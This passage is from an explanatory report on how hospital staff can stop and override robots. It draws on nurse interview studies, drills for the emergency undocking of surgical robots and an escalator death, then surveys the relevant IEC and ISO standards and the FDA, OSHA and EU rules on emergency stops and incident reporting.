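Two studies asked nurses about robots. Taylor, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Coordinating Clinical Teams*, spent three months designing robots with nurses from five American hospitals. The nurses imagined a robotic crash cart (a trolley of resuscitation equipment) that would drive itself to the bedside, open the right drawers and guide the team through each step. They also wanted it to "stop the line" when a doctor skipped a safety protocol or touched something sterile with an unsterile hand. As a neutral third party, the robot would spare the nurse from confronting the doctor.

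This idea reverses the usual arrangement by having the robot interrupt people. It addresses the daring step, because a robot doesn't risk its career by objecting. The noticing and judging steps would then depend on the robot's sensors and software. Doctors would learn to ignore the robot if it objected wrongly several times a day. If it stayed silent during a real error, the nurse might take the silence as approval.

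In the second, more recent study, *Inpatient Nurses’ Anticipatory Perspectives on Assistive Robots*, Tan, Chan and Taye (2026) interviewed 16 nurses on four general wards in Singapore. Most were in their twenties, and none had regularly used robots at work. Several worried about relying on robots too much, and one said staff would still have to check the robot. Another said that people "should know how to override it and take over" when a robot malfunctions. The nurses also wanted small trials first and hands-on training during working hours.

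Both studies collected views, and neither recorded anyone stopping a real machine. Those views may not predict what staff would do, since the Canadian students all knew that something was wrong and many still did not act decisively. Tan and colleagues' interviews suggest that nurses will accept responsibility for overriding a robot if the hospital gives them time to learn how.

### The escalator at Davis station

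Even a marked stop button that anyone may press can go unused. Shortly before five in the morning on 27 February 2026, Steven McCluskey fell at the bottom of an escalator at Davis station in Somerville, Massachusetts. The steps caught his shirt, which tightened around his throat. According to Perez, surveillance video shows riders passing him for more than twenty minutes, and none of them pressed the stop button. A transit employee stopped the escalator at 5:21, and McCluskey died ten days later.

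Two of the riders pulled at him briefly before moving on, so they had noticed him, thought he needed help and been willing to give it. The video cannot show what any of the riders were thinking, but these two may not have seen the button, or may not have thought of switching off the machine to help a man on the floor. The others may have misjudged what they saw, for instance by taking him for drunk.

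If five people each had a 30% chance of pressing a stop button and decided independently, at least one would press it 83% of the time. But people influence each other, and when each sees that nobody else is alarmed, the group can be little more likely to press it than one person alone. Even so, Perez cites research on surveillance footage of public conflicts that found at least one bystander intervened in nine cases out of ten.

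People on a ward, especially visitors, could overlook a delivery robot's stop button in the same way. A hospital should not count passers-by as a safeguard just because it has labelled the button. Telling a steward that stopping the machine is her job ought to help, although no study of hospital robots has compared stewards with passers-by.

### Removing a surgical robot in an emergency

Drills with surgical robots provide the best measurements of the last step. During robotic surgery, the machine's arms are attached, or docked, to tubes that pass through the patient's skin. If the patient's heart stops, the team has to take out the instruments, detach the arms and move the robot away before anyone can safely start chest compressions.

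For *Resuscitation during robotic-assisted pelvic surgery* (2026), Hübler, Hensel and colleagues ran such drills in real operating rooms in Dresden. Each of the six teams had a surgeon, a surgical assistant, two surgical nurses, an anaesthetist and an anaesthesia nurse. Four or five minutes into the simulated operation, the monitor showed that the patient's heart had stopped pumping. The teams then had a debriefing, learned a flowchart and repeated the drill the same day. Three to five months later, they had to do it again without warning.

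The average time from the start of the emergency to the first chest compression fell from 58 seconds in the first round to 47 in the second and 32 in the surprise round. The slowest time fell from 106 seconds in the first round to 41 in the last. Hübler and colleagues also cite earlier drills by Patki and by Huser that produced similar gains. In *Emergency Undocking Curriculum in Robotic Surgery*, Ballas, Cesta and colleagues (2019) trained 21 gynaecologists and trainees, with actors playing the rest of the team.

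| Drill | What the researchers timed | Before training | After training | When they measured it again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hübler and colleagues | Start of emergency to chest compressions | 58 s | 32 s | After 3 to 5 months |
| Patki | Time to resuscitation | 101 s | 48 s | No later surprise round |
| Huser | Time to resuscitation | 71 s | 25 s | No later surprise round |
| Ballas and colleagues | Recognising the need to undock to opening the abdomen | 139 s | 89 s | After 4 weeks |

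The Dresden teams took about 30 seconds to remove the robot in the first round and 33 in the last. They began removing it after 7 seconds instead of 19, although this change was not statistically significant across all three rounds. They also lost less time between removing the robot and starting compressions. By the last round, every team switched on the lights, up from a third in the first, and 83% called for help from outside the room, up from 33%. Better coordination therefore seems to account for most of the gain. Other teams made similar mistakes. In a study by Zattoni and colleagues, cited in *Assessment and application of non-technical skills in robotic-assisted surgery*, 70% of errors came from doing tasks without a clear sequence.

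The skill apparently lasted for several months, but the evidence is thin. Hübler and colleagues had no untrained comparison group, team membership changed between rounds, and everyone had gained experience with the robots in the meantime. The effect on patients is unknown. Hübler and colleagues cite a study in which survival rose from 14.7% to 17.1% when resuscitation began within two minutes, but even the slowest drill met that limit. In the study by Ballas and colleagues, participants knew that the course was about speed, and the surgeon who graded them knew which attempts came after training.

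It is uncertain how often staff need to undock a robot in an emergency. *Perceived learning curve of the nursing team* reports that seven of 25 members of a Brazilian robotic surgery team had experienced a real emergency undocking, mostly after power failures or unstable systems. In *Emergency undocking in robotic surgery*, Ryan, Shakir and Francis (2026) assume for planning their research that it happens in 0.1% to 1% of operations. At the lower rate, a nurse who attends 200 robotic operations a year would see one every five years, which is hardly often enough to learn the procedure on the job.

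Some of what a nurse has to know is not obvious from looking at the machine. *Standardising robotic system setup* warns that staff cannot drive the robot's cart away while any arm is still docked. To open an instrument that is gripping tissue, they may need a hexagonal key from the sterile set, and after a power failure they may have to move the cart with a manual lever. Even a nurse who recognises the danger and is willing to act can lose a minute looking for the key.

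Ryan and colleagues also asked a panel of up to 52 experts what a team should do. In the most urgent cases, 41 of 42 agreed that the bedside team should not start removing instruments without explicit instruction from the surgeon at the console. One instrument may be clamping a bleeding vessel, and only the surgeon may know which. A team can reconcile this with stop authority by letting anyone halt the robot's movement or declare an emergency, while the surgeon decides the order in which instruments are removed.

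The rule is still weak if the surgeon freezes or disagrees. In a cardiac arrest, the anaesthetist is likely to see the problem first and would have to persuade the surgeon before anyone could remove an instrument. The panel included only two anaesthetists and nobody who worked mainly as a scrub or circulating nurse. Ryan and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested the rules in practice. A hospital that adopts this rule should decide in advance who gives the instruction if the surgeon does not.

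### Training, protection and feedback

No study has tested a complete programme for getting hospital staff to stop robots. The recommendations below are inferences from drills with surgical robots and experiments on speaking up.

The whole team should train together in the room where the machine is used, because training only junior staff doesn't change how senior staff behave. The surgeon or senior nurse should practise inviting objections before the machine starts. In some drills, an instructor playing a senior colleague should insist that everything is fine. In others, the machine's display should look normal while the patient is clearly in trouble. These drills would give staff practice in the judging and daring steps, which a drill with an obvious cardiac arrest barely tests.

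Everyone who works near the machine should press its stop button at least once, with no patient attached, and then use the brake release or lowering control. If a clinical engineer is present, the same press can also count as the button's maintenance test. A surprise drill three to five months later would show whether staff have kept the skill, and yearly practice after that seems a reasonable minimum. Hübler and colleagues' hospital plans to add the robot drill to its compulsory annual resuscitation training.

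Protection from reprisal has to cover more than dismissal. Anaesthetists expected repercussions, and *South Korean Nurses' Experiences of Speaking up for Patient Safety* lists fear of retaliation and the wish to stay on good terms with mentors among the reasons nursing students keep quiet. A written policy can keep stops out of performance reviews, charge the lost operating time to the hospital instead of the ward, and give complaints about retaliation to someone outside the department, though it cannot stop a surgeon from being cold to a nurse afterwards. If the hospital also makes stopping a duty, as Virginia Mason did, a nurse can say she had no choice. But managers should not use that duty to punish someone who honestly failed to notice the danger.

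The person who pressed the button should get feedback the same day, even if the investigation will take weeks. Someone senior should thank her, even if the stop was needless, and later tell her what the engineers found. Otherwise she hears only about the delay she caused. A needless stop is also useful information, since it may mean that the robot's normal movements look dangerous and that staff need to know what to expect.

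Counting stops, like counting alerts, does not show how many dangers staff missed or let pass. Staged faults avoid this problem because the hospital knows how many there were. It can make an unloaded lift robot move wrongly during a rehearsal and record whether anyone stops it, how quickly, and, if nobody does, which of the four steps failed. Even if staff stopped the robot in ten out of ten independent tests, the true failure rate could still be as high as 26% at 95% confidence. The hospital would need 59 successes in a row to bring that upper limit below 5%.

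## The technical standards that apply

The maker decides what a stop button does before staff practise with it. Makers base many such decisions on technical standards written by committees of engineers, companies and officials. Most of these standards are for makers to follow, and only one of those below is written for the organisation that runs the robots.

### Whether the machine has a medical purpose

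Which standards apply depends first on whether the manufacturer intends the machine for a medical purpose. If so, the IEC 60601 family for medical electrical equipment applies. If not, the machine comes under standards for service robots, driverless trucks or industrial robots.

A surgical arm is a medical device because its maker sells it for operating on patients, but a robot that carries linen or blood samples is not, because its delivery work is much the same as it would be in a hotel.

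A lift robot can be a medical device or a service robot, depending on what its maker sells it for. If it is sold for transferring patients who cannot move themselves, regulators will usually treat it as a medical device, as they do ordinary patient hoists. A nearly identical arm sold for lifting boxes is a service robot, and it may never have been tested with a person in a sling. The same distinction applies to exoskeletons, which are robots that people wear. One that helps a patient relearn to walk is a medical device, while one that supports a nurse's back is a service robot.

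Some robots have both medical and non-medical uses. Alter-Ego, the robot being tested in Milan, fetches water but can also stand in for a doctor working remotely. ISO's draft standard *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* (2024) applies to a robot with several intended uses if any one of them is within its scope. The maker of a robot with both kinds of use may therefore have to meet medical and non-medical standards.

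### Risk management and the general medical standard

ISO 14971 is the standard for managing the risks of medical devices. The manufacturer works out how the device could hurt someone, estimates each risk from the probability and severity of the harm, reduces it, and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

Suppose a surgical robot halts because of a fault once in 1,000 operations, and one of its instruments is clamping a blood vessel for 5% of the operating time. If faults occur at random moments, the robot will halt with a vessel clamped about once in 20,000 operations. A hospital with 500 robotic operations a year would expect this once in 40 years. A maker whose robots perform a million operations a year would expect it 50 times a year. The maker is therefore much better placed than any one hospital to see the problem and decide what the instrument's jaws should do when the robot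 halts.

IEC 60601-1 sets the general requirements for the basic safety and essential performance of medical electrical equipment. Collateral standards add requirements on a topic, such as usability or electromagnetic interference, and particular standards add to or change the requirements for one type of machine. A particular standard takes priority over the general one.

### Surgical robots

The particular standard for surgical robots is IEC 80601-2-77, published as IEC's *Medical electrical equipment* (2019). It calls them "robotically assisted surgical equipment" because an earlier working group had defined medical robots as medical electrical equipment with a degree of autonomy, and some surgical machines have none. Regulators also felt that "robot" implied that the machine performed the operation instead of the surgeon. Under the earlier group's definition, a da Vinci might not be a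 medical robot, so a hospital policy on robots should list the machines it covers.

The standard applies to equipment that places or manipulates an instrument, including a camera, inside the body. It would cover a humanoid sold to hold the camera in sinus surgery, a task the Unitree G1 has performed on a cadaver. An ultrasound robot that only presses a probe against the skin seems to fall outside the standard, though it is still medical equipment.

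Two of the standard's essential performance requirements cover partial failures of the robot. There must be no unacceptable risk if information essential to the surgery is degraded, or if the robot's control of an instrument's motion is degraded. A halt could stop an instrument that is moving incorrectly, but if it also blanks the surgeon's screen, it could remove information the surgeon needs.

IEC also defines a protective stop differently from many machine makers. An industrial robot normally triggers its own protective stop, but on a surgical robot a person may trigger it too. It stops the motion but leaves the software able to help the operation resume. It can also be combined with switching off the energy to an instrument, which would suit a bone-milling robot whose cutter should lose power while its arm holds still. An annex compares the protective stop with an emergency stop. Because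 the term has two meanings, staff training should describe what each button does to the arms, instruments and camera, and not rely on its name.

Surgical robots often work with lasers, endoscopes, operating tables and other equipment that has its own particular standard. That standard and the surgical robot standard both apply. If they conflict over how the devices interact, the surgical robot standard takes precedence.

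If a device meets the minimum requirements, its remaining risks are presumed acceptable "unless there is objective evidence to the contrary". Incident reports can contribute to that evidence, although the weaknesses of the FDA's database show how hard it can be to establish a cause from such reports.

IEC amended the standard in November 2023 (*Amendment 1*), so a certificate that cites only the 2019 edition may be out of date. A draft of a further revision, IEC's *Medical electrical equipment* (2026), excludes equipment intended for radiotherapy. *Surgery 4.0* places stereotactic radiosurgery at the same level of autonomy as robotic bone milling, but under the draft, different standards would apply to them.

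### Other medical machines, software and security

IEC 80601-2-78 covers medical robots for rehabilitation, assessment, compensation or alleviation, according to the title of the Japanese version listed by the Japan Robot Association (JARA). A walking exoskeleton for patients is a typical example.

IEC 60601-1-10 covers physiologic closed-loop controllers, which adjust a treatment according to a measurement from the patient's body. It matters for pumps and ventilators, but a hospital that looks only for standards with "robot" in the title will miss it.

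IEC TR 60601-4-1, the technical report that divides autonomy into generating, selecting, executing and monitoring, gives makers guidance but sets no requirements. A maker can use it to describe how autonomous its machine is, but a hospital should not accept a reference to it as proof that the machine is safe.

Three other standards concern how makers develop their products. IEC 62304 covers the life cycle of medical device software, IEC 81001-5-1 covers the security of health software, and IEC 62366-1 covers usability engineering. All three matter for stopping a device because a software update can change what a button does, an intruder can send a false stop command, and a nurse in gloves may press the wrong button if two look alike. The 2019 surgical robot standard incorporates IEC 62366-1 into its own requirements.

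### Service robots and the revision of ISO 13482

ISO 13482 is the main safety standard for robots without a medical purpose. The 2014 edition covers personal care robots, and a revision extends to service robots in personal and professional use. ISO members voted on the draft revision between August and November 2024, and ISO registered a final draft on 24 July 2025. In mid-June 2026, ISO still listed the final draft as awaiting approval. A hospital ordering a robot should ask which edition the maker used, because the revision won't apply to robots made before its publication.

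Under the 2024 draft, the maker addresses most hazards in a fixed order: design the hazard out, then add safeguards, then inform the user. To limit harm from collisions, for instance, a maker could first make the robot lighter and slower, only then add sensors and a stop button, and finally put warnings in the manual.

The draft has sections on stopping functions, braking, restarting, power failure, and moving a robot in an emergency. The last matters when a robot has stopped in front of a resuscitation team. It also has new sections on cybersecurity and robots that use lifts. The draft refers makers to the general standards for emergency stops and control reliability, but takes precedence where it differs from them.

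How reliable a safety function must be depends on how severe the harm could be, how likely it is, and whether a person could avoid it. The last is easy to misjudge in a hospital, where a patient in traction, unlike an adult visitor, cannot step away from a delivery robot. The draft warns makers to consider whether a general standard's figures for how fast people approach a machine are relevant to elderly people and children. A hospital should therefore ask which people the maker had in mind when it judged that they could get out of the way.

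The draft excludes medical devices and has no requirements for transporting people, and ISO has removed the 2014 edition's clauses on robots that carry people. This leaves a gap for a lift robot that its maker does not sell as a medical device. A separate ISO working draft, *Robotics — Safety requirements*, would set common rules for industrial and service robots, but it also excludes medical devices and the transport or lifting of people. ISO 10535 is an established standard for patient hoists, but a maker would still have to deal with the hazards of a hoist that senses and moves by itself. A hospital should therefore be wary of a patient-lifting robot whose maker says it has no medical purpose.

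### Driverless trucks, UL 3300 and industrial robots

ISO 3691-4 covers driverless industrial trucks, which the draft of ISO 13482 excludes. An automated tug that hauls linen wagons through a basement tunnel may come under the truck standard, while a small cabinet that delivers medicines to wards looks more like a service robot. It is less clear which standard applies when the tug takes the lift to a public floor. The hospital should then ask whether the maker's risk assessment included patients and visitors.

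UL 3300 is a North American standard for service, communication, information, education and entertainment robots. It could apply to a robot that greets visitors or delivers meals. An American maker may cite UL 3300 where a European maker cites ISO 13482, so a hospital comparing their robots can't assume that both were built to the same requirements.

ISO 10218 is the main standard for industrial robots. The 2025 edition states functional safety requirements more clearly and adds requirements for cybersecurity and for robots that work alongside people, according to The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025). Part 2 of the standard, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), covers the integration, operation and maintenance of robots in industrial settings.

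A robot arm that sorts specimen tubes in a closed hospital laboratory could reasonably come under ISO 10218, since the work and surroundings resemble those in a factory, but an arm on a ward would not. The Workerbot9, a production robot that German developers want to adapt for nursing, might meet ISO 10218 in the factory, but that would not show that it is safe beside a confused patient who tries to hold its hand.

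### Legged robots and humanoids

ISO is developing *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, a standard for robots that balance by active control, including legged machines with or without arms. It is at the committee draft stage, in which the responsible committee reviews the text. Novanta's *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built* dates the start of development to July 2025 and gives a three-year timeline, which points to publication in about mid-2028. Novanta supplies robot components and takes part in the working group.

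Balancing robots need different rules for stopping because they may fall if they lose power. A category 0 stop, which cuts power at once, can bring a wheeled cabinet to rest but make a humanoid collapse onto someone beside it. The robot may have to keep its motors on to stand still, or lower itself to the floor before the power is cut. In its proposal for the new standard, ISO noted that the driverless truck standard excludes such robots and that ISO 10218 does not address the risks of mobility.

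The new standard will still be a poor fit for hospitals. It covers industrial environments and excludes hazards connected with strong magnetic fields, specific hygiene requirements and ionising radiation. Hospitals have all three, in MRI rooms, operating rooms and radiotherapy departments.

A second document, ISO's *Robotics* (July 2026), describes performance tests for how legged service robots move. ISO does not intend these tests to verify safety requirements, so a robot could do well in them and still be unsafe near a patient.

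The revision of ISO 13482 could apply to a humanoid that carries supplies, since it covers mobile service robots and includes sections on stability while moving, carrying loads and colliding. But Prather, in *The Future of Humanoid Standards*, argues that existing standards overlook dynamic stability and contact with untrained users. Prather works for ASTM, which writes standards, and so has an interest in new ones. The point about untrained users is still strong for hospitals, where visitors may assume that a humanoid can see them and understand what they say.

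### ISO 31101 and the organisation that runs the robots

ISO 31101, published in November 2023 as ISO's *Robotics* (2023), covers organisations that use service robots to provide a service. One of its examples is carrying goods to hospital patients. The standard grew out of a Japanese proposal, according to *New International Standard for Safe Operation of Service Robots* (2023), an announcement by Japan's economy ministry, METI. In JIS Y 1001:2026, Japan replaced the text of its existing national standard, the Japanese Standards Association's *Requirements for safety management system of robot service using service robots* (2019), with the international text.

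According to ISO, some risk always remains after a robot's maker has finished designing it, and the organisation using the robot has to manage that risk. The maker supplies information on safe use, and the organisation reports back what it learns in operation. A hospital may run the robots itself or pay a contractor, called an "operator agency" in the standard, to run them. In either case, the organisation that plans and provides the service keeps overall responsibility for its safety.

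The standard uses a cycle of planning, doing, checking and acting on the results. A hospital introducing a delivery robot could apply it like this:

1. Set the scope. The hospital writes down which robots, routes and tasks it is dealing with. It must consider the robot's owner, the owner of the site, the authorities, any contractors, the maker and the users.
2. Assign roles. Top management adopts a safety policy, provides staff and money, and makes sure that everyone knows who has which responsibilities and authority.
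3. Assess the site. Staff walk the routes at a busy hour and on a night shift, looking for slopes, blind corners, fire doors and places where patients practise walking. They compare these conditions with the limits the maker has set.
4. Reduce the risks. The hospital might lower the robot's speed outside the physiotherapy department or keep it out of a corridor during visiting hours.
5. Train and inform people. Staff learn to stop, free and move the robot, and signs tell visitors what it does.
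6. Prepare for emergencies. The hospital rehearses a fire alarm, a resuscitation call and a patient trapped against a wall.
7. Monitor and review. Managers examine incidents and audits, correct what went wrong, and reassess the route if the robot, the software or the ward changes.

The third step depends on the conditions of use that the maker assumed in the design, which ISO calls the robot use restriction. These include the surroundings, the users, the training they need and the maintenance. If a maker assumed a level floor and a hospital corridor slopes, the maker's braking distance may be wrong for that corridor, even though the robot is working as designed.

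A hospital can also take on the maker's role without realising it. If it combines robots, sensors and networks into a system itself, it takes on the responsibilities of a robot system provider, including certification against the relevant safety standards where necessary. Connecting a delivery robot to the hospital's own lifts and doors could therefore bring these responsibilities in addition to the IT work.

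The standard also covers trials, so the Sherbrooke hospital could have applied it to its robot THEO before routine service began. ISO notes that the parties involved and their requirements generally change when a trial moves to commercial use, so an assessment made for a pilot with one robot may not be adequate for a fleet of four.

ISO's possible measures of safety include operating time without an accident, the number of near misses, the number of staff with safety qualifications and the number of emergency tests. The near-miss count has the same weakness as other counts of reports. Counting emergency tests at least shows whether the hospital has practised its response, though timing that response would be more useful.

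ISO 31101 sets requirements for safety management, not product safety, so following it cannot make a badly designed robot safe. It can also be applied to robots other than service robots, so a hospital could use the same system for lift robots and surgical robots, alongside the medical standards their makers follow. ISO argues that experienced operators had already run robots safely and that newcomers needed the method in writing. This is plausible, but a hospital could produce all the documents and still have no one on the night shift who can release the brakes.

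### The standards compared

In the table below, some entries in the last column are questions that a hospital should put to the maker.

| Standard | Machine | Who must act | Stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 14971 | Any medical device | Maker | Has the maker compared the risk of stopping with the risk of continuing? |
| IEC 60601-1 | Medical electrical equipment | Maker | Essential performance limits what a stop may safely interrupt |
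| IEC 60601-1-10 | Closed-loop pumps and ventilators | Maker | What does the machine do if it loses the patient's measurements? |
| IEC 80601-2-77 | Surgical robots | Maker | Defines a protective stop that a person or the machine can trigger, after which the operation can resume |
| IEC 80601-2-78 | Rehabilitation robots | Maker | How does a patient strapped into the robot get out after a stop? |
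| ISO 13482, 2024 draft | Service robots | Maker and supplier | Has sections on stopping functions, braking, restarting and moving the robot in an emergency |
| ISO 3691-4 | Driverless industrial trucks | Maker | What is the braking distance with the heaviest load? |
| UL 3300 | Service, information and entertainment robots | Maker | Can an untrained visitor find and use the stop? |
| ISO 10218 | Industrial robots | Maker and system integrator | Does the button stop the whole installation or only the arm? |
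| ISO 31101 | Services that use robots | Hospital or other service provider | Defines the operator as the person or agency designated to start, monitor and stop the robot, and covers emergency preparedness |

### A bed-moving robot

NEURA's robot for moving hospital beds is an example of how to apply the table. The robot transports only empty beds, so it probably has no medical purpose. If so, the standards for medical equipment would not apply to it, although an electric hospital bed is itself medical equipment and its maker may restrict what can tow it.

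The next decision is whether ISO 3691-4 or ISO 13482 applies. A machine that hauls a heavy load along a set route resembles a driverless truck, which ISO 3691-4 covers, but one that shares corridors and lifts with patients resembles a service robot, which ISO 13482 covers. The hospital should ask NEURA which standard it used and why. If NEURA used ISO 3691-4, the hospital should also ask how the robot detects a child, a person on crutches or someone lying on the floor. If NEURA used ISO 13482, the hospital should ask for the braking distance with the heaviest bed attached, since a robot that stops quickly alone may take much longer with a bed.

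ISO 10218 does not apply to robots on a hospital ward, because a ward is not an industrial environment. In the United States, UL 3300 might be relevant if the maker has certified the robot as a service robot.

Under ISO 31101, the hospital would be the service provider and NEURA would be the robot system provider. NEURA would also be the owner, since it leases the robot out. The hospital would have to consider NEURA's requirements as owner, but it could not leave the corridor assessment to NEURA. If the hospital hired a cleaning company to run the robots, that company would be the operator agency and would need its own trained staff on each shift.

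Suppose that a ward is short of porters and a patient is sent to radiology in a bed pulled by the robot. The robot and the corridor are the same, but the maker's limits no longer hold. The 2024 draft of ISO 13482 has no requirements for carrying people, so conformity with it would not show whether the patient is safe. A sudden stop that shakes an empty bed could pull on the patient's drip or throw her against the rail. The hospital should not allow this use unless the maker has designed and tested the robot for it. A written ban is worth having, but a sensor that prevents the robot from moving an occupied bed would be more reliable on a night shift.

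### Learned behaviour

The scope statements and section headings of the ISO 13482 draft, the 2019 surgical robot standard and ISO 31101 do not mention machine learning. The most closely related section is the ISO 13482 draft's section on autonomous decisions and actions, which includes verification. General requirements still apply to a robot with a learned model, because a collision causes the same harm whether it results from a written rule or a model, but it is hard to decide how much testing of the model is enough.

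A software update can change how safely a robot behaves after its maker has tested it. A maker may test a delivery robot in March and send it a retrained vision model in June. The new model may recognise wheelchairs better but walking frames worse, even though the robot's brakes and stop button are unchanged. ISO 31101 has a section on planning changes, which a hospital could apply by testing each new model on the ward before the whole fleet receives it. The hospital can only do this if the vendor announces its updates, so it should require that in the contract.

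The surgical robot standard has a different limitation. Its working group agreed in 2019 that the machine only assists and that the surgeon keeps some control or supervision. A future robot that uses a learned model to plan and carry out a whole procedure would not fit that assumption well, even if the surgeon were watching and could stop it.

### Mixed fleets

A product standard mainly covers one kind of machine, but a hospital may run five kinds in one corridor. When the fire alarm sounds, one robot may stop where it is, another may drive to a parking place, and a third may wait for a lift that has been switched off. Together, the robots could block the exit even if each one's response would be acceptable alone.

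The ISO 13482 draft deals with part of this problem in its sections on using one control device for several robots and several control devices for one robot. But it doesn't cover medical robots or many driverless trucks, and robots made before its publication will remain in use for years. The hospital therefore has to test the machines together, which it can do as part of the risk assessment and emergency planning in ISO 31101. A simple test is to send all the robots out, sound the alarm and check whether a bed still fits through the corridor.

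A hospital can reduce confusion by putting the same kind of label on every machine, stating what the stop button halts and what it leaves running.

### Who on the ward may stop a robot

ISO 31101 comes closest to answering this question, but its definition of an operator doesn't fit a hospital ward well. In the standard's restaurant example, the operator enters the destination and starts the delivery robot. For Turbo Teddy, the operators would be the pharmacy staff in the basement of the main hospital, who are far from the robot when it reaches a patient.

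"Third parties" are people near the robot who neither benefit from the service nor run it. ISO notes that they generally know little about the safety of the particular robot. A visitor is clearly a third party, and a nurse from another ward might be one too, although she may be the only person close enough to press the stop button.

The standard's definition of an operator does not forbid these people from stopping the robot, and the standard requires top management to assign and communicate responsibilities and authorities. A hospital can use that requirement to state that anyone may halt a delivery robot's movement, name a steward on each shift to take over afterwards, and specify who may restart it. It should not copy the definition into its policy without adding these rules, because staff could conclude that only the operator may press the stop button.

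## What the law requires of makers and hospitals

A hospital that ignores ISO 31101 usually breaks no law, because a technical standard is not binding until a law, a regulator or a contract refers to it. Legislators still depend on standards. Sharma and Pursiainen point out that laws and policies on AI set broad limits, while voluntary standards are often more precise. For example, a law may require a robot to be safe and leave the details of how it stops to a standard.

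### How a voluntary standard gains legal force

In the United States, the FDA publishes a list of recognised standards for medical devices. A maker that applies to sell a device can declare that it meets one of these standards, which reduces the evidence it has to submit on that point, but a false declaration is illegal. The maker may instead prove safety another way. Occasionally the FDA makes a standard mandatory by writing it into its regulations. Since February 2026, its rules on makers' quality systems have incorporated ISO 13485, so most makers must now follow it.

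The European Commission asks the European standards bodies for a standard and then publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal, which makes it a harmonised standard. A maker that follows it gets a presumption of conformity, meaning that authorities assume the product meets the legal requirements the standard covers unless they can show otherwise. A maker can use its own method instead, but must prove that the method is good enough.

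New harmonised standards can take years to replace old ones. The Commission recently gave makers five years to adapt to a standard on symbols for medical devices, according to RAPS's *Euro Roundup*. Meanwhile, devices on the same ward may lawfully follow different editions of a standard.

### The FDA's routes to market

A maker of a robotic or closed-loop device normally reaches the American market by one of three routes.

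| Route | What the maker has to show | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | The device is substantially equivalent to one already lawfully on the market | da Vinci, TSolution One |
| De Novo classification | The device has no equivalent, but its risk is low or moderate and specific controls can manage it | AquaBeam (2017) |
| Premarket approval | Scientific evidence on the device itself gives reasonable assurance that it is safe and effective | MiniMed 670G insulin system (2016) |

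The 510(k) route helps explain why fewer than half of the surgical robots in the review by Lee and colleagues came with data from clinical testing, since a maker can often show equivalence with laboratory tests. The weakness is that small differences can add up when each new robot is compared only with an earlier one. But requiring a full clinical trial for every new instrument or software correction would also delay changes that make a robot safer.

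The FDA has reviewed closed-loop devices by more than one route. The MiniMed 670G, which measures glucose and adjusts the insulin dose, went through premarket approval. Three years later the FDA used the De Novo route for Control-IQ, software with a similar function, and created a category that later products can enter through 510(k). A hospital therefore can't tell from the route how much a device does on its own.

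The FDA has no general rule requiring medical robots to have an emergency stop. Its reviewers assess how a device stops using the maker's risk analysis, recognised standards and any special controls for that type of device. FDA guidance from 2023 on closed-loop devices also discusses what a device should fall back to when its automatic control fails, but it is not binding.

### Planned updates to a learned model

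Makers normally need a new FDA submission before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. This is inconvenient for machine-learning models that engineers retrain several times a year. In December 2022 Congress authorized the FDA to approve such changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan.

The plan has three parts. Take a robotic ultrasound system whose maker wants to retrain the model that finds the patient's liver:

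1. The description of modifications lists the changes, such as retraining on images from more patients with obesity.
2. The modification protocol sets out how the maker will collect data, retrain and test the model, and which results it must achieve before release.
3. The impact assessment compares the benefits and risks of the changes, including how one change might affect another.

If the new model passes the tests in the plan, the maker can release it without a new submission. A change outside the plan, such as letting the arm press harder, would probably need one.

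The plan is an agreement between the maker and the FDA, so a hospital has no say in it. The FDA recommends that makers disclose in the labelling that a device has such a plan, which helps a hospital identify the devices for which it needs a contract term requiring notice of updates.

### What American hospitals must report

Reporting is a hospital's main duty to the FDA. Under 21 CFR Part 803, a hospital must tell both the FDA and the maker within ten working days if a device may have caused or contributed to a death. It must report a serious injury to the maker within the same period, and to the FDA only if it doesn't know who the maker is. An injury is serious if it threatens life, causes permanent damage, or needs treatment to prevent permanent damage. The ten days start when the hospital's medical staff learn of the event, even if nobody has yet told the risk department.

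The maker then has 30 calendar days to report to the FDA, or five working days if it must act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to the public. Suppose a lift robot drops a patient, who breaks a hip. If the hospital takes its full ten working days and the maker its full 30 calendar days, the FDA learns of the injury about 44 days after the staff did.

The rule counts user error as a possible cause, along with malfunction, poor design and poor labelling, so a hospital still has to report if it concludes that a nurse pressed the wrong button. The rule also treats employees as patients if a device seriously injures them in the course of their duties. Its definition of a patient does not mention visitors.

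A hospital does not have to report a malfunction that hurt nobody, even if a robot's sling slipped and a nurse had to catch the patient. The maker must report a malfunction that would be likely to cause death or serious injury if it happened again, but it can do so only if somebody tells it about the malfunction. This is one reason to expect few near misses in the FDA's database.

### American workplace law and delivery robots

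A delivery robot is not a medical device, so Part 803 does not apply to it. The main federal safety law that covers it is the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970, which OSHA enforces. OSHA has no standard specifically for robots, so it relies on general machinery rules and on the Act's general duty clause, which requires employers to keep the workplace free from recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm to employees.

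To enforce that clause, OSHA has to show that a hazard existed, that the employer or its industry recognised it, that it was likely to cause death or serious harm, and that there was a feasible way to reduce it. A voluntary standard can help show that the hazard was recognised and that reducing it was feasible. If ISO 13482 lists a collision hazard and describes protection against it, a hospital would find it hard to argue that nobody in the field knew about the hazard.

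The clause protects employees but not patients or visitors. OSHA also usually cannot halt a machine on its own authority. An inspector who finds an imminent danger can ask the employer to remove it, but if the employer refuses, the government has to ask a federal court for an order.

### Medical devices and machinery in the European Union

Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, makers of all but the lowest-risk devices generally need a certificate from a notified body, an independent organisation designated by a national authority to assess products. The regulation puts closed-loop therapeutic devices in the highest class if their built-in diagnostic function largely determines how they treat the patient. So an automated insulin system can be in the highest class in the EU but the middle one in the United States.

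Makers must report serious incidents to the national authority within 15 days of learning of them, or 10 days if someone died. The regulation only tells member states to encourage hospitals to report, but some countries go further. German law requires professional users and operators to report suspected serious incidents.

Delivery robots come under machinery law instead. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, replaces a 2006 directive. It applies from 20 January 2027, corrected from 14 January in the original text, according to the machinery safety firm IBF Solutions.

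The Machinery Regulation requires machines to have an emergency stop wherever one would reduce the risk. For autonomous mobile machines, it also provides for a supervisor who receives information from the machine remotely and can stop it, restart it or send it to a safe position. The law therefore covers the remote supervisor of a delivery robot, but has no equivalent provision for an on-site steward.

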